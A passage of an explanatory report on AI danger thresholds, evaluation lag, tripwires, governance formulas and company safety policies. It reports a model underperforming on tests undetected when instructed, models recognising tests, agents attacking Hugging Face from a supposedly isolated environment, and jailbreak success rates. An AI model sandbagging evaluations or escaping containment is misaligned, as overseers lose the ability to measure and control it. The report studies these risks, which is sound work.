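They put danger on a single scale. The newest model's true level is y_t, the threshold is y\*, and the sensitivity r(y) describes how well the available tests detect ability at level y. Evaluators report the highest level at which any test succeeded, which gives a lower bound on the danger. The chance that they have noticed the crossing is

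P = 1 − exp(−∫ r(y) dy), integrated from y\* to y_t

Only tests whose difficulty lies between the threshold and the model's true level can show that the model has crossed the threshold. A model can pass easier tests without having crossed it, and the paper assumes that the model fails all harder ones.

In the paper's examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per period. The strong tests are four times as sensitive as the weak ones.

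| Tests | Chance of never noticing | Average delay if noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Close to 0 | 0.5 periods |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| Strong up to level 6, very weak above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| Weak up to level 6, very weak above | 40% | 1.27 periods |

If the developer raises the threshold to a level where the tests are very weak, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%, even with the strong tests. Evaluators therefore need good tests both above and below the threshold. If they put all their effort into the hardest tests, they would not see models approaching it.

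The safety-margin formula should include this kind of delay. If one unit of danger is one doubling and doublings take four months, an average delay of 1.5 units is six months. Adding those six months to the nine in the earlier example raises the margin from 4.8 to 13.5.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily work out the sensitivity of real tests, so their numbers are illustrative. Their model also leaves out false alarms. They do warn that people working to a deadline may dismiss a correct first warning as a false positive and then spend their effort justifying the dismissal.

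*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) added the cost of evaluations to the model. In this version, ability grows along METR's original trend, doubling about every 7 months, and evaluators test a new system every 3 months from 2025 to 2030. A task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. A full evaluation covers tasks ranging from those the system completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. Evaluators who can't afford all of it drop the hardest tasks first. Because cost doubles with task length, the last doubling in length takes about half the budget.

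Bova then simulated two ways of scoring the results. The first, which fits METR's S-curve and reads off the time horizon, detected the crossing on time even after large budget cuts. The second adds up success rates weighted by difficulty, much as ordinary benchmarks do. Unless the budget was close to full, it detected the crossing late, and often not at all, because a system can't earn points on tasks left out of the test.

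The comparison favours the S-curve because the simulated systems succeed and fail according to exactly that curve. METR uses this method on real models, and in May 2026 it still couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because it had too few long tasks.

The choice of trend matters even more. Bova's threshold is 2²⁰ seconds, or 291 hours, about two weeks around the clock or seven ordinary working weeks. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 and doubling every 7 months, the horizon would reach the threshold in late 2029. If GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September 2026 and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach the threshold in July 2027. Evaluators who had scheduled their hardest tasks based on the first date would be more than two years late if the second were correct.

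### Tripwires and buffers

A developer also has to decide which abilities should have a threshold. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls these abilities tripwires and ties each one to a commitment that the developer will delay any model with that ability until certain safeguards are in place.

Few abilities meet his conditions for a good tripwire. The ability must have a plausible route to harm, with a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards must be hard enough to need advance preparation, since a developer can adopt easy ones now. Someone must be able to design a test for the ability, and it must be an ability that might arrive fairly soon.

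Karnofsky suggests six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that could guide a non-expert and one for AI that could improve a state's weapons programme. Two concern hacking. The other two are for AI that could make mass persuasion much cheaper and AI that could automate AI research.

He pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could practically run. For weapons, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. A developer can then test the skills that the limit eval requires, using tests that are easier to run, and a model that fails those is probably far from the tripwire. If a model passes the limit eval, no better test is left to show that it is safe, so the developer should assume that the danger may be real.

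The laboratory trial with 153 novices was close to what he had in mind. Tests like this take too long to give early warning, but they are useful for checking whether an earlier warning was justified.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) starts from a different problem, which is that people discover a risk and nobody acts, as happened with OpenAI's internal alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It applies rules adapted from the bank regulations that followed the 2008 financial crisis to models that companies use internally.

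In the first layer of his system, company testers and outside researchers report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes each report to a group of specialists who have already agreed on what to do, and can also see patterns that no single company can, such as the same safeguard failing at two companies.

The second layer sets how strict a company's controls must be. It uses a score for how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, and two calculated quantities:

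compute at risk = training computation × autonomy × reach

red-team hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Autonomy, reach, independence and access are all numbers between 0 and 1. With his example weights, 1,000 hours of testing count as 1,000 if testers have full access to the model's internals, but only 200 if they have ordinary public access. Any discount for testers who aren't independent is then applied to these figures. Controls become stricter when more compute is at risk or less testing has been done.

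Controls also tighten when the leading models improve faster and relax when they slow down. This is consistent with the safety-margin formula, which requires a wider margin when the doubling time is shorter. Averages over past months react slowly to a jump, so Mehta adds a second trigger that tightens controls on a model as soon as it crosses a level declared in advance.

Reach may be the weakest of these numbers. A model in a sealed test environment would score close to zero, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for highly capable models, but doesn't say how high it should be. He also concedes that the formulas could create false assurance, and that neither of the US agencies he would put in charge has the power to demand reports. He proposes testing the measurements in exercises first,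 which nobody has done yet.

### OpenAI's hacking thresholds

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement | Safeguards |
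|---|---|---|
| 5 February | First model treated as High, as a precaution | Misuse monitoring, and a pilot of wider access for trusted security professionals |
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Monitoring of all Astra agents in place; stricter isolation under way; work that didn't yet meet the new rules paused |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Stronger refusals and monitoring ready for release; advanced hacking functions limited to testers; some small training runs still on hold |

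OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the August judgement rested on a few days of tests and expert opinion. By September there was much more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones. While taking it, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

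When the August alarm came, OpenAI was already training Astra and using it internally. That left no lead time for those uses, so the company had to pause work. It could still delay the release, and did so until 3 September, 27 days after the alarm. But a company can delay only its own models, so this would not have delayed a rival's model with the same abilities.

The High rating came six months before the August judgement, so it could have served as an early warning for Critical. OpenAI strengthened its protection against misuse with each release in that period, but it overhauled the isolation of its research systems only after the attack on Hugging Face in July.

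The safeguards had drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking.

Safeguards also leave gaps. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attacks should be harder because OpenAI also uses other filters and can ban accounts.

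### Tests that can't rule an ability out

A failed test is reassuring only if the model was trying to pass. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do badly on some tests without getting caught when OpenAI instructed it to. That doesn't show that Astra would hide its abilities without being told to, but a low score from a model like this is weaker evidence of inability than the same score from an older one. Anthropic lists a related limitation of its August risk report, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

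When tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, the developer has to decide whether to assume the model has it. OpenAI has treated such models as dangerous in hacking, and Anthropic has done the same in biology. This makes late alarms less likely but false alarms more likely.

### Companies that judge themselves

Each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, which triggered safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did at least as well on AISI's simulated company network but triggered nothing, because Anthropic had no threshold for hacking.

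The paper credits Mythos Preview with 6 completions in 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 with 2, but the 6 came from the newer version of Mythos Preview, so the gap was smaller when the two models were released. The proposed remedy would require stronger safeguards for any model that completes the simulation even once, whichever company made it, so it doesn't depend on the gap. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, though no rule required it to.

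Self-assessment can produce an inconvenient answer, as when OpenAI's rating of Astra delayed its own flagship. Some outside evidence also supports the view that OpenAI's models have become very good at hacking. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used that specialised model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified them as high severity.

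### Promises that companies can change

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Mehta notes that version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

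The reason is that if one company stops while others continue, the others will build the most advanced models, and the world may be no safer. This argument has some force, but the change removes the pledge in a close race, when it would matter most. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin includes the change in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied with a list of costly steps that Anthropic had taken, including delaying Mythos.

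The new goals have dates, but Anthropic can still train its next model if it misses them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set in February, to build an internal method that finds weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as its outside testers do. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 2027, and it finished in October 2026. This is real progress, and anyone can check the dates.

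OpenAI is also rewriting its policy, the Preparedness Framework. Much of it dates from 2023, and models are now reaching its thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI says it is making the change because models have become dangerous during training and testing, so safeguards have to start before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document the safety of a leading model before they continue its reinforcement learning.

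Some of these changes are improvements, and a policy that nobody could revise would keep using the doubling time from the year it was written. But their timing makes them hard to trust. Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI research and for novel biological weapons in the same months that its models were approaching them.

A company can also slow down without a binding promise. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new advanced model to help build the next one. Its CEO, Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the difference to the pressure to keep up with rivals. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*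 reports that Amodei considers even six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei also wants a law that requires independent tests and lets regulators block a release or a training run, so that a company could no longer waive its own threshold.
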